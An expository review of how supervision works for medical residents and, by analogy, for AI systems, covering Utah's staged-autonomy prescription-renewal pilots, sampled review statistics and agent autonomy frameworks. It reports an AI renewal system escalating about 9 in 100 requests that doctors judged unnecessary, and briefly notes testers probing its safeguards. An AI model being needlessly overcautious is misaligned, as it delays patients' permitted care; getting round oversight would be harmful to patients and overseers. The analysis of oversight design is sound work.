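In the Toronto emergency departments that Friedman and colleagues studied, doctors logged 28 misreadings in six months that they considered important. The corrected reading came an average of 8.6 hours after the first, and in one case after two days. Of the 28 patients, 19 had left before the correction. The doctors thought the misreadings had caused extra pain in five cases and a longer hospital stay in seven, but no deaths or lasting damage. They were busy and had to log each case themselves, so they probably didn't log them all.

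The largest study of harm is Son, Hong and colleagues (2022). *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies* examined eight years of cases in which a Seoul hospital contacted patients it had already sent home because the attending disagreed with the resident about a CT or MRI scan. This happened to 759 of 171,419 emergency patients (0.4%). Of the 686 who could be followed, 147 were admitted and 41 had a serious consequence, which was a delayed operation in 40 cases and intensive care in the other. None died in the hospital within 30 days.

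That is about one serious consequence for every 4,200 emergency patients. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the study left out patients who were already in the hospital when the correction came, and any of the 73 patients the researchers lost track of may have done badly. The night residents were also senior and could call on specialist faculty, so the result reflects on-call supervision and later review together. We can infer little from it about a new doctor whose only safeguard is a reread in the morning.

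The evidence is mixed on whether a longer delay does more harm. Son and colleagues found that 24% of patients needed admission when the final report took more than nine hours, compared with 17% when it came sooner, and the difference remained after adjustment. But delayed operations and other serious consequences were equally common in both groups (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.53 to 1.91). There were only 41 such cases, so the study could have missed a large difference.

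Delays in correcting a resident's mistake can be dangerous. *Incidence and predictors of discrepancies in radiology resident interpretations of coronary CT* describes a resident who overlooked an emergency patient's completely blocked heart artery, which doctors treated two days later. Residents in that study missed or underestimated serious narrowing in 34 of 766 patients and overestimated mild narrowing in 48. One of the 48 had an invasive test of the heart's arteries that showed only moderate narrowing, and a later reading can't undo an unnecessary procedure like that.

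In Nottingham, Dean and colleagues checked the records of patients with discrepancies two years later and found no documented harm, even among the 18 with major ones. This is reassuring, but with only 18 such patients, the true share of major discrepancies that lead to harm could still be as high as 15%, by the formula used earlier for error-free cases.

A correction also has to reach the patient. Mellnick and colleagues found that 502 patients had gone home by the time the attending spotted the discrepancy. For findings that could wait, radiologists contacted patients or their family doctors themselves, by telephone or registered letter. They still lost 8% of these patients to follow-up, which matters because a finding that can wait a month can still be a small cancer.

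Many hospitals now have an attending issue final reports through the night. *Overnight attending radiologist coverage decreases imaging-related emergency department recalls* (2021) compared two years before such a change with one year after it. The number of patients who had to return because of their scans fell from 54 and 61 in the two earlier years to 7 in the later one, or from about six per 1,000 patients to fewer than one.

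This is the closest available comparison between later review and immediate reading by a qualified reader. The fall in recalls is too large to be chance, and it meant that about 50 fewer people a year got a worrying call and had to make a second trip. But part of the fall follows automatically from the change. Once an attending has issued the final report at 2 a.m., nobody routinely rereads the scan at 8 a.m., so the attending's mistakes no longer lead to recalls. The study counted returns to the hospital, not injuries, so the benefit to patients' health is unknown.

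### Learning from discrepancies

Programs can use discrepancies to decide what to teach. AuntMinnie's *Discussion of on-call mistakes helps residents* describes a radiology department that collected 322 discrepancies, looked for patterns and presented the common mistakes to its residents. Over the next eight months, the discrepancy rate for children's scans fell from about 1% to 0.5%, and the usual spike when new residents start in July did not appear. There was no comparison group, so other changes in the department may explain some of the improvement, but a program loses little by trying this.

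Using the same figures to rank residents is much riskier. *Attending Radiologist Variability and Its Effect on Radiology Resident Discrepancy Rates* (Wildenberg, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that attendings differed widely in how readily they recorded a discrepancy. In simulations, these differences had a large effect on residents' rates.

The mix of cases also affects discrepancy rates. Discrepancies became more common with each year of training in Mellnick's study (1.31% in the third postgraduate year, 1.88% in the fifth) and less common in Weinberg's. The increase in Mellnick's study is unlikely to mean that residents get worse with practice. Dean and colleagues suggest that senior residents may read more of the complex scans and commit to an answer more often.

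### Reading a chart

An attending can check a resident's reading of a scan against the scan itself, but a clinic note contains only what the resident wrote, so the attending can't tell from the note alone whether a finding was made up.

In the simplest form of chart review, the resident writes a note and the attending reads and cosigns it. The attending sometimes does this during the visit or immediately afterwards, as Medicare's primary care exception requires, and sometimes much later. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) tested how well such notes match what happened. Observers followed nine emergency residents through 180 patient visits and recorded the conversations. The residents thought they were in a time-and-motion study.

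Observers confirmed only 38.5% of the body systems that the notes recorded as covered in questions to the patient, and 53.2% of those recorded as examined. Attendings had also signed the notes. The first figure is low partly because the researchers counted a stock phrase, that all other systems were negative, as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Without that phrase, the figure rises to 54.2%. The observers were following the residents, so they may also have missed some examinations done by attendings.

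The residents' notes were much more reliable for examinations related to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, the observers could not confirm 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat, but only 3 of 55 examinations of the abdomen or genitals. The rate was higher for patients with chest pain or breathlessness, where they could not confirm 4 of 38 documented heart and lung examinations. An attending reading one of those four notes would have been falsely reassured about the problem that brought the patient in.

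Notes also leave things out. *Lost in transcription* (Treloar, Ting and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 135 bedside discussions on surgical ward rounds in Australia with the notes, which interns mostly write. Of 1,230 points important to the patient's care, the notes omitted 28.3% and recorded 4.1% wrongly. One patient said she still felt nauseous, but her note recorded that she denied nausea. The most accurate intern recorded 88.9% of the important points correctly and the least accurate 35.5%, even though everyone knew they were being filmed.

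A chart can make care look better or worse than it was, depending on the item. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, includes a study in which records captured only 31% of the occasions when doctors gave advice on quitting smoking, but almost never mentioned such advice when there had been none. Berdahl and colleagues found charts that overstated the care given, probably because electronic templates make it easy to document an examination with one click. The software can also affect what charts contain. *The effect of electronic health record software design on resident documentation* (Rodriguez Torres, Huang and colleagues, 2017) found significant changes in how often charts contained recommended items after an eye clinic moved its residents to a new version of its record system.

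### Agreement and errors in chart review

Reviewers usually agree on what a chart contains. In Berdahl's study, two researchers who separately extracted the contents of the same notes agreed at least 96% of the time. Their agreement doesn't show that the notes were accurate, because both were reading the same text. Agreement is lower when reviewers judge the care itself, and according to PSNet it is only moderate on whether an adverse event took place.

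Reviewers can still find many errors in charts. *Medical errors in primary care clinics* reports an audit of 1,753 records in which reviewers found errors in managing the patient in 53.2% and medication errors in 41.1%. Medical assistants had seen most of these patients, so the rates don't apply to residents. The more useful finding is that reviewers couldn't tell whether there had been a medication error in 27.9% of the records. A program that counts such charts as error-free will underestimate its error rate.

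A chart may not show whether anyone supervised the care. In *Comparing physician associates and foundation year two doctors-in-training*, reviewers read 40 emergency records from England, written by junior doctors or physician associates (clinicians without a medical degree). Three records contained errors that would have altered treatment. The reviewers agreed that a senior doctor had seen the patient in one of these cases, but this was unclear from the other two records.

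The remedy in general practice is to discuss the chart with the person who wrote it. *Random case analysis* (Morgan and Ingham, 2013) describes one way to do this with Australian trainees. The supervisor picks a recent record at random and reads it with the trainee, who adds details from memory. The supervisor asks why the trainee chose this diagnosis over another, then asks what would change if the patient were 75 or if her headache woke her at night. They finish with feedback and a plan for what the trainee should learn next.

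Letting the trainee choose the cases could bias the result, as it could with performance ratings, and he can't pick out cases in which he unknowingly made a mistake. The discussion can show that his reasoning was better or worse than the note suggests, but it depends on his memory and honesty. Morgan and Ingham cite evidence that discussions of charts chosen in other ways are valid and reliable, but say their own version needs formal evaluation.

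There is no evidence that any of this protects patients. Treloar and colleagues did not study whether bad notes led to bad outcomes, and the support for random case analysis is for its use in teaching and assessment, not for its effect on patient safety. No trial seems to have assigned residents' patients to either on-call supervision or later review alone. A program that lets residents see clinic patients with only a later chart review therefore relies more on its judgment of the residents and the low risk of the visits than on proof that the review works.

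### Reviews that nobody does

A policy can require a review that doesn't take place. *How often do physicians review medication charts on ward rounds?* (Looi and Black, 2008) reports a study of this at Auckland City Hospital, where junior doctors filled in the medication charts by hand. While covering for absent colleagues, Looi joined the rounds of 21 consultants over 26 weeks and noted whether each one looked at the chart for at least 15 seconds. The consultants did not know about the study.

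General physicians looked at 77% of charts on routine rounds and 65% on the first round after admission. The lower rate on the first round is more worrying because that round is the first opportunity to catch a mistake in what a junior doctor has just prescribed, although the difference could be due to chance. Workload probably affected how many charts were checked. Consultants checked 88% of charts in specialties whose rounds never exceeded eight patients, compared with 61% in the others.

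The study was small, and its fifteen-second threshold for a review was lenient. If consultants look at 65% of charts and notice half the errors in them, they catch about a third of all errors. Looi and Black believed that checking charts reduces prescribing errors but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence for it.

Problems found in review also don't always get fixed. In *Ten-year results of quality assurance in radiotherapy chart round*, reviewers found 105 cases in which the record lacked proper documentation of the relevant scans. Staff later corrected 48 of them.

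### How much a sample can catch

Few clinics have time to review every case, and many would have to review only a sample. Suppose a resident handles 1,000 cases and makes a serious error in 1% of them, and the attending reviews a random 10%. The 100 cases she reviews would include about one of the roughly 10 errors.

The chance that she catches at least one error is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p × d)^n

Here p is the error rate, d is the share of errors she recognizes when she sees them, and n is the number of cases she reviews. If she recognizes every error, the chance that she catches at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If she recognizes only half, it is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. The same arithmetic applies to any sampled review, including one of prescriptions written by an AI system.

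| Cases reviewed out of 1,000 | Chance of catching at least one error, if the reviewer spots all | If the reviewer spots half | Average errors left uncorrected (spots all / spots half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 9 / 9.5 |
| 250 | 92% | 71% | 7.5 / 8.75 |
| 500 | 99% | 92% | 5 / 7.5 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99% | 0 / 5 |

A review of 250 cases is quite likely to show that the resident makes serious errors, but it leaves at least three-quarters of those errors uncorrected. Sampling is therefore useful for monitoring a resident but does little to protect individual patients. Overnight radiology protects them better because an attending normally rereads every scan.

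The sample is also smaller than it looks if reviewers skip cases. If the attending opens only 65 of her 100 charts, which was the rate on Auckland's first rounds after admission, her chance of catching an error falls from 63% to 48%, even if she recognizes every error she sees.

One error in 100 reviewed cases does not prove much about a resident. A resident with a 3% error rate has a 95% chance of at least one error in those cases, but a resident with a 1% rate still has a 63% chance. An attending who finds an error should review more cases before drawing a conclusion, as should one who finds none but has other reasons for concern.

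A reviewer can catch more errors with the same effort by choosing riskier cases to review. At the rates Weinberg and colleagues report, 100 MRI scans would contain about four major discrepancies and 100 ultrasound scans fewer than one. Time of night is a less certain guide. *Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents* links higher error rates to shifts longer than ten hours, but Dean and colleagues found no significant difference between hours of the night.

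A sample of risky cases will overstate the resident's overall error rate, so part of the sample should stay random. The attending should also choose the cases after the shift, because a resident who knows which notes the attending will read can take more care over those.

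## Staged autonomy for AI in clinical care

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system that does most of a doctor's work on the request. The system belongs to Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. For now, a doctor approves each renewal. If the system performs well, the state will let it send renewals straight to the pharmacy, with every case reviewed afterward at first and only a sample later. This is the fullest real-world test so far of staged autonomy, which means gradually expanding what an AI system may do without prior approval as evidence accumulates.

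Doctronic needs special permission because state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own rules, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The waiver comes from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend a particular rule for one company while it gathers evidence, if the state's professional licensing division agrees.

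### How the system renews a prescription

The signed agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), describes the steps. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose, matches the name to the patient, and checks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. If it finds one with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

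The system then asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it still works, and whether they have had any side effects, new illnesses or new allergies. It also checks for interactions with the patient's other medicines and asks about any laboratory tests that are due. It applies clinical guidelines to the answers and either approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or refers the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

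The system must refer a case to a doctor if it is too complex, falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists see a label marking the renewal as AI-generated and can send it back to a doctor. A resident on call at night often has no second person checking the order. But a patient who doesn't connect her dizziness with her blood pressure pills may not mention it, and nothing would then prompt the system or the pharmacist to involve a doctor.

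The system can renew only about 190 common drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is loose, since the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust by blood test. Under the memorandum, patients who take certain blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone also need blood tests on file.

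### The three phases

| Phase | What doctors review under the signed agreement | Nearest arrangement in residency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal for the first 250 patients, before it reaches the pharmacy | An attending who must agree before the resident acts |
| 2 | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, afterwards | After-the-fact review of every case |
| 3 | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards | After-the-fact review of a sample |

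The first phase doesn't match any of the three ACGME supervision levels. Nobody watches the system work, but a doctor must approve each renewal before it takes effect. This is possible because a renewal can usually wait a few hours, whereas an attending can't approve a needle's path between the moment the resident chooses it and the moment the needle enters the patient.

Published accounts disagree about what the figure of 250 refers to. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, a law firm's summary, says that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the signed agreement counts 250 patients in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state has since changed the rule, and each group of drugs now advances separately after its own 250 prescriptions. The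 law firm's summary is therefore close to the current rule, but not to the signed agreement.

The change is a clear improvement. Suppose 2% of requests are for blood thinners. Under the old rule, the system could have left phase one after renewing about five of them, with the rest of its renewals being for allergy tablets and blood pressure pills. Separate counts follow the same principle as EPAs, in which a resident earns autonomy for one activity at a time. Even so, 250 renewals without a serious error would still be consistent with a true rate of serious errors of up to about 1.2%.

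Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that phase. But the agreement requires doctors to review every case in phase two; the 10% sample applies to phase three. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (April 2026) confirms that phase two requires a clinician's review "soon after the prescription is issued".

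If a doctor reads every renewal within a day or two, she can stop most wrong prescriptions before the patient has taken many pills from a 90-day supply. Reviewing only a sample removes this protection for most patients.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the system, but it sets no score required to advance. The state's AI office must approve the move to phase two. It therefore has the same role as a clinical competency committee, with the same risk that outsiders can't tell how good the evidence had to be.

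### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report them as percentages, which come to roughly the following for every 100 requests:

| Outcome | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **System advised renewal** | **72** |
| First doctor agreed | 66 |
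| First doctor wanted more information, but a second thought renewal appropriate | 4 |
| Neither doctor thought renewal appropriate on the information available | 2 |
| **System escalated to a doctor** | **28** |
| Doctor agreed with the escalation | 19 |
| Doctor thought it overly cautious | 9 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. The 91% is the better measure because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had not agreed, so the second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also checked the other renewals and queried 9% of them, both doctors would have agreed with the system in only about 83% of cases.

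A query did not necessarily mean the system had made an error. The first doctor often wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and doctors differ over how much they need. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, because no system can agree with every doctor when doctors disagree. But the agreement rate does not show whether any patients received a drug they should have stopped taking.

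The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they worked from the information the system had collected, like an attending who reads a resident's note without seeing the patient. They could notice that a blood test was missing, but not that the patient had misunderstood a question. The sample was also small. The state has begun an independent review, which could use doctors from outside the company. To catch errors in the information the system collected, some of those doctors would have to interview patients again themselves.

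When Doctronic applied to the state, its proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the system's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. The company's two founders co-wrote the study. The 99.2% and 91% figures come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't mean the system got worse. Two clinicians can recommend the same treatment for a cough without agreeing on its cause, and in the same study the system's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of cases. A renewal depends more on what has changed since the last visit. The earlier result was therefore a weak basis for predicting how the system would do at renewals, much as a resident's record in the clinic is a weak basis for letting her run the intensive care unit.

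The system's caution meant that about 9 in 100 patients waited for a doctor unnecessarily. The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. But any such adjustment risks approving some of the 19 requests that doctors thought the system was right to escalate, and results from before the adjustment can't show how many.

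About three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the cases in which doctors and the system disagreed as carrying at most "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to defeat the safeguards found possible weaknesses, though the state thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. Because a doctor approves every renewal in this phase, the lack of reported incidents is evidence about the system and its supervisors together, and the later phases remove part of that supervision.

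The state also had no robust evidence of benefits by then. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce had promised to track whether patients take their medicines more regularly, but the state put off most of those measurements until safety was better established.

### The licensing board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after patients could already use the system. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor checks whether the dose is still right and the drug still works, and looks for side effects and interactions. Without that assessment, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

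The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that it could change or cancel the pilot at any time. This was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, since phase one adds a doctor's review to the system's questions. But the board's main objection was about what happens once renewals no longer need a doctor's approval, and phase one can't settle that.

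In its May 6 memorandum, the AI office compares the pilot with other ways Americans renew prescriptions and argues that Doctronic's system should not have to meet a standard that ordinary care doesn't. Pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from their records alone, and busy clinics often approve requests without much individual review. But the office concedes part of the board's argument, acknowledging that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. A pharmacist may know the customer and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, while the system has only the answers to its questions and a list of past prescriptions.

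The office considered requiring either access to the patient's full medical record or a free video visit. It recommended that Doctronic only encourage these and record why patients decline, because a strict rule would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. That is a reasonable trade-off for low-risk drugs. The office proposed tighter conditions for riskier drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, the system would have to ask about bleeding, warning signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations, and send the patient to a doctor if the patient reported any of these. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (a sedative used for headaches).

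Responsibility was another weak point. In its terms of service, Doctronic claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed that neither term should apply to renewals in the pilot, and the state now forbids participating companies from broadly disclaiming liability. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, but under the agreement the licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal the system authorized. Patients can still sue, but the doctor is less exposed than an attending, who answers for whatever the resident does.

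Other critics want better evidence before phase two. The American College of Physicians (ACP) urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued in May that the state cannot safely treat renewal as a low-risk administrative task. The state and the board have since formed a working group that reviews proposals for new pilots.

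### The newer pilots and their pass marks

Utah has extended the approach to other companies. Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not for antipsychotics or controlled substances. It must hand the patient over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. A third company, August AI, also has a renewal pilot.

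In early October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). It also signed contracts with the University of Utah's health system and Intermountain Health, a large hospital group (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). By then the state had announced partnerships with outside evaluators, who will vet new proposals.

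Some of the newer systems are allowed to do more than renew an existing prescription. Expect Fitness may assess patients and recommend physical therapy exercises. Nolla Health may diagnose mild acne and issue a first prescription. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) describes Nolla's program as having three stages. Nolla's system can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. Starting a treatment is usually a bigger responsibility than continuing one, but wrongly prescribing an acne cream will probably do less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner. The state seems right to judge the risk by the drug as well as by the type of task.

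Unlike Doctronic's agreement, these pilots have numerical pass marks:

| Pilot | Before the prescription is sent | Agreement needed to advance | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | One doctor reviews each renewal | No published figure | All of phase two, then 5% to 10% |
| Legion Health | One doctor reviews each of the first 250 requests | Above 98%, then above 99% over the next 1,000 | All of the next 1,000, then a monthly random sample |
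| Nolla Health | Two independent doctors approve each prescription | At least 95%, with no missed exclusion rule | Weekly review, then at least 10% a month |

Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would miss both numerical standards, while its 97% rate would meet Nolla's but not Legion's. A pass mark therefore means little until the state defines agreement, including whether a second doctor can overrule the first.

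Chance also affects the result. To exceed 98% over 250 requests, Legion's system can have at most four disagreements. If its true agreement rate were 97%, it would have about a 13% chance of passing, and if the true rate were 99%, it would have about an 11% chance of failing. Those odds are tolerable for a first gate followed by another 1,000 reviewed cases. But a disagreement over requesting a blood test counts the same as one over a dangerous renewal, so Nolla's separate ban on missed exclusion rules is a useful addition.

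Nolla's pilot also requires the company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which the system immediately loses its autonomy and doctors again review every prescription. Residency programs rarely reduce a resident's autonomy that quickly for more than one patient.

Seven months into Doctronic's partnership with the state, the pilot was still in phase one. The agreement was due to end in October 2026, a year after the parties signed it, and the AI office has to decide on any extension. The slow progress suggests that the state is not advancing the system on a timetable, and the state deserves credit for that. It also means that the published results cover only renewals that a doctor approved first.

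### An entrustment scale for AI

Agreement with doctors mainly measures ability, and supervisors of residents look for more than that. Gin and colleagues (2025), in *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, adapt entrustment to AI tools and propose a scale for deciding how far to rely on them. They judge a tool's trustworthiness for a particular task by three qualities: ability (whether it performs the task accurately), integrity (whether it is honest and transparent, for instance about its sources), and benevolence (whether its behavior fits ethical principles). Roger Mayer's model of trust is based on the same three qualities.

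The paper concerns education. Its examples include screening medical school applications and appraising the quality of feedback, where a mistake can be unfair but won't physically harm a patient. Its scale is not a validated test of whether an AI system may prescribe, but its categories are useful for finding gaps in Utah's evidence. The pilot has numbers for ability. For integrity, the system logs each decision so that reviewers can trace it, but a log doesn't prove that the recorded reasons produced the decision.

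Benevolence is the hardest quality to apply to software. An attending can reasonably ask whether a resident puts the patient first, but with a commercial system it makes more sense to ask what its developer trained it to achieve and how the company earns money. The state tells companies to treat an escalation as the system working correctly, and it writes the agreements so that companies gain nothing from escalating less. Auditors could test this by checking whether escalations fall after an update and whether doctors think the cases no longer escalated should have been.

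### Licensing AI like a doctor

Each of Utah's agreements covers one company and one product, on terms the parties negotiate. Some doctors would prefer a general licensing system. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman et al., 2025) raised the possibility, and Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed licensing in JAMA in May 2026. Eric Bressman, of the University of Pennsylvania, has argued that AI tools increasingly work like human clinicians and need common standards for when they are ready to practice. He points out, TechTarget reports, that medicine standardized training to protect patients from "uneven training and unproven practitioners".

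Utah is considering a similar approach, modeled on the stages of a medical career, as one of four long-term options in the state's slides. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then enforce standards in practice. The other options are permanent collaboration with a supervising physician, structured clinical trials, and monitoring throughout the product's life.

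Common standards would fix a real problem, since a system's pass mark now depends on which agreement its developer signed. But a medical license is a poor model for the scope of an AI system's permission. The license is very broad, and it is mostly hospitals and specialty boards that limit doctors to what they can do well. Utah's pilots instead rely for their safety on allowing each system to do only what its agreement lists. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford who also advises the state, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received. This would be easier under a broad license than under permission that covers one activity at a time and has an expiry date.

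A digital residency would also have the weaknesses of medical residency. Surgery residents' final ratings did not predict their later patients' outcomes, so a supervisor's final rating of an AI system might predict little either. The state would need to track patients' outcomes after licensing a system, which would be easier for one widely used system than for thousands of separate doctors.

### When a doctor approves the diagnosis first

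Google's researchers have tested prior approval on a harder task than renewing a prescription. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of the company's experimental medical chatbot, AMIE. g-AMIE questions the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. It then drafts a case summary, possible diagnoses and a plan for a primary care physician, who can edit them and decides what to tell the patient. The physician remains accountable but doesn't have to be present for the conversation.

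The study used 60 simulated cases, in which actors played the patients. It compared g-AMIE with two groups working under the same ban on giving advice: one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision, and one of primary care physicians. Supervising physicians reviewed the work of g-AMIE and both groups, and the assessors did not know whose work they were judging.

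g-AMIE did better than both groups at taking histories, summarizing cases and proposing diagnoses and plans. The final decisions, after the supervising physician's review, were also better when g-AMIE had done the groundwork. Reviewing its work took physicians less time than complete consultations had taken in an earlier study.

The comparison was probably unfair to the clinicians, as the paper acknowledges. They don't normally interview patients by text while withholding all advice, and they had little chance to get used to it. The better final decisions also don't prove that the supervision worked. If g-AMIE's drafts were better, a physician who approved them all unread would have got better results too. To measure the value of the approval step, researchers would need to plant serious errors in the drafts and count how many the physicians caught.

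AMIE has since been tested with real patients, though not in the g-AMIE arrangement. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 adults discussed their symptoms with AMIE by text before an urgent primary care appointment. Human supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety reasons. AMIE's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Blinded assessors rated its diagnoses and the safety of its plans about as highly as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

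The study had no comparison group, and with only 100 patients, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. All the patients went on to see a doctor, who had another chance to correct a wrong suggestion. AMIE was under direct supervision throughout, like a PGY-1 resident in the first weeks of training.

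## Rules for raising and lowering an AI agent's autonomy

A company that lets an AI agent answer customers or change software usually has to write its own rules for when the agent may do more and when it must do less. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose rules that closely resemble those of medical residency. Both work for Pheo, which has built a system to apply these rules.

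### The Digital Apprentice

In this proposal, an agent holds autonomy separately for each skill, as a resident does for each EPA. The same agent might send appointment reminders on its own while a person still approves each of its replies to complaints. Each skill moves through four tiers:

| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Take in examples of a professional's work, without producing anything | Guides what the agent infers |
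| Sandbox | Write drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Prepare work for real use | Approves each item before it has any outside effect |
| Autonomous | Do the task under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

A skill leaves the observation tier once a person authorizes it. For later promotions, the system divides the agent's work into batches and calculates the share of each batch that a person had to correct. The skill moves up only if it meets all of these conditions:

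- the correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier
- the correction rate is no higher than a fixed threshold
- enough of the work passes a quality score, if the organization has a validated one
- a person authorizes the promotion, and the system records this

The software lowers a skill's tier without anyone's approval as soon as the correction rate rises above a set limit, or when requests look too unlike those the agent has handled before. To regain the tier, the skill must meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorization. These rules sensibly make demotion easier than promotion, whereas clinical competency committees find it easier to promote a resident than to demote one.

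The condition that corrections must have fallen is less sensible, and the fixed threshold would be enough without it. An agent that needed no corrections three batches ago can't improve on zero, so it can't advance. An agent whose true correction rate stays at 2% needs luck to advance, because with 50 items per batch it has only about a 35% chance of needing fewer corrections than it did three batches earlier.

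The last promotion is also a big step, from a person approving everything to a person handling only exceptions. Utah's pilot has a stage in between, where a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.

The evidence for the proposal is thin. Weber and Taneja ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, and another AI model scored the answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system organized a professional's methods and style into guidance for the agent. When requests moved to a new topic, the score fell to 0.930, and a change of technique brought it back to 0.957. Weber and Taneja ran no significance tests, and they did not promote or demote an agent, so the rules remain untested.

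### Other scales for agents

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) names its autonomy levels after office job ranks. An "intern" agent may only observe and report, a "junior" recommends actions for a person to approve, a "senior" acts and then notifies people, and a "principal" works autonomously within its domain. A medical intern does far more than an "intern" agent, since she treats patients from her first day.

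The framework sets minimum periods of two, four and eight weeks before successive promotions. It also requires security checks, evidence of business value, a record free of critical incidents, and sign-off by named people. People must accept more than 95% of a junior agent's recommendations before it can become a senior agent. Time in post is as weak a measure here as in residency, because an agent might handle anywhere from ten to ten thousand cases in four weeks.

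Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and asks the agent for help, while an observer can only watch and switch the agent off. They mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from ability. A designer can require even a very capable agent to ask before each action, just as a skilled resident may need an attending in the room for a particular patient. Their scale describes the levels well but, as Weber and Taneja point out, it doesn't specify what evidence would justify moving an agent between them.

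### How users extend an agent's autonomy in practice

Many users of agents make these decisions informally, as attendings do on a shift. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, examined how they do so with Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval.

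Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. That share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

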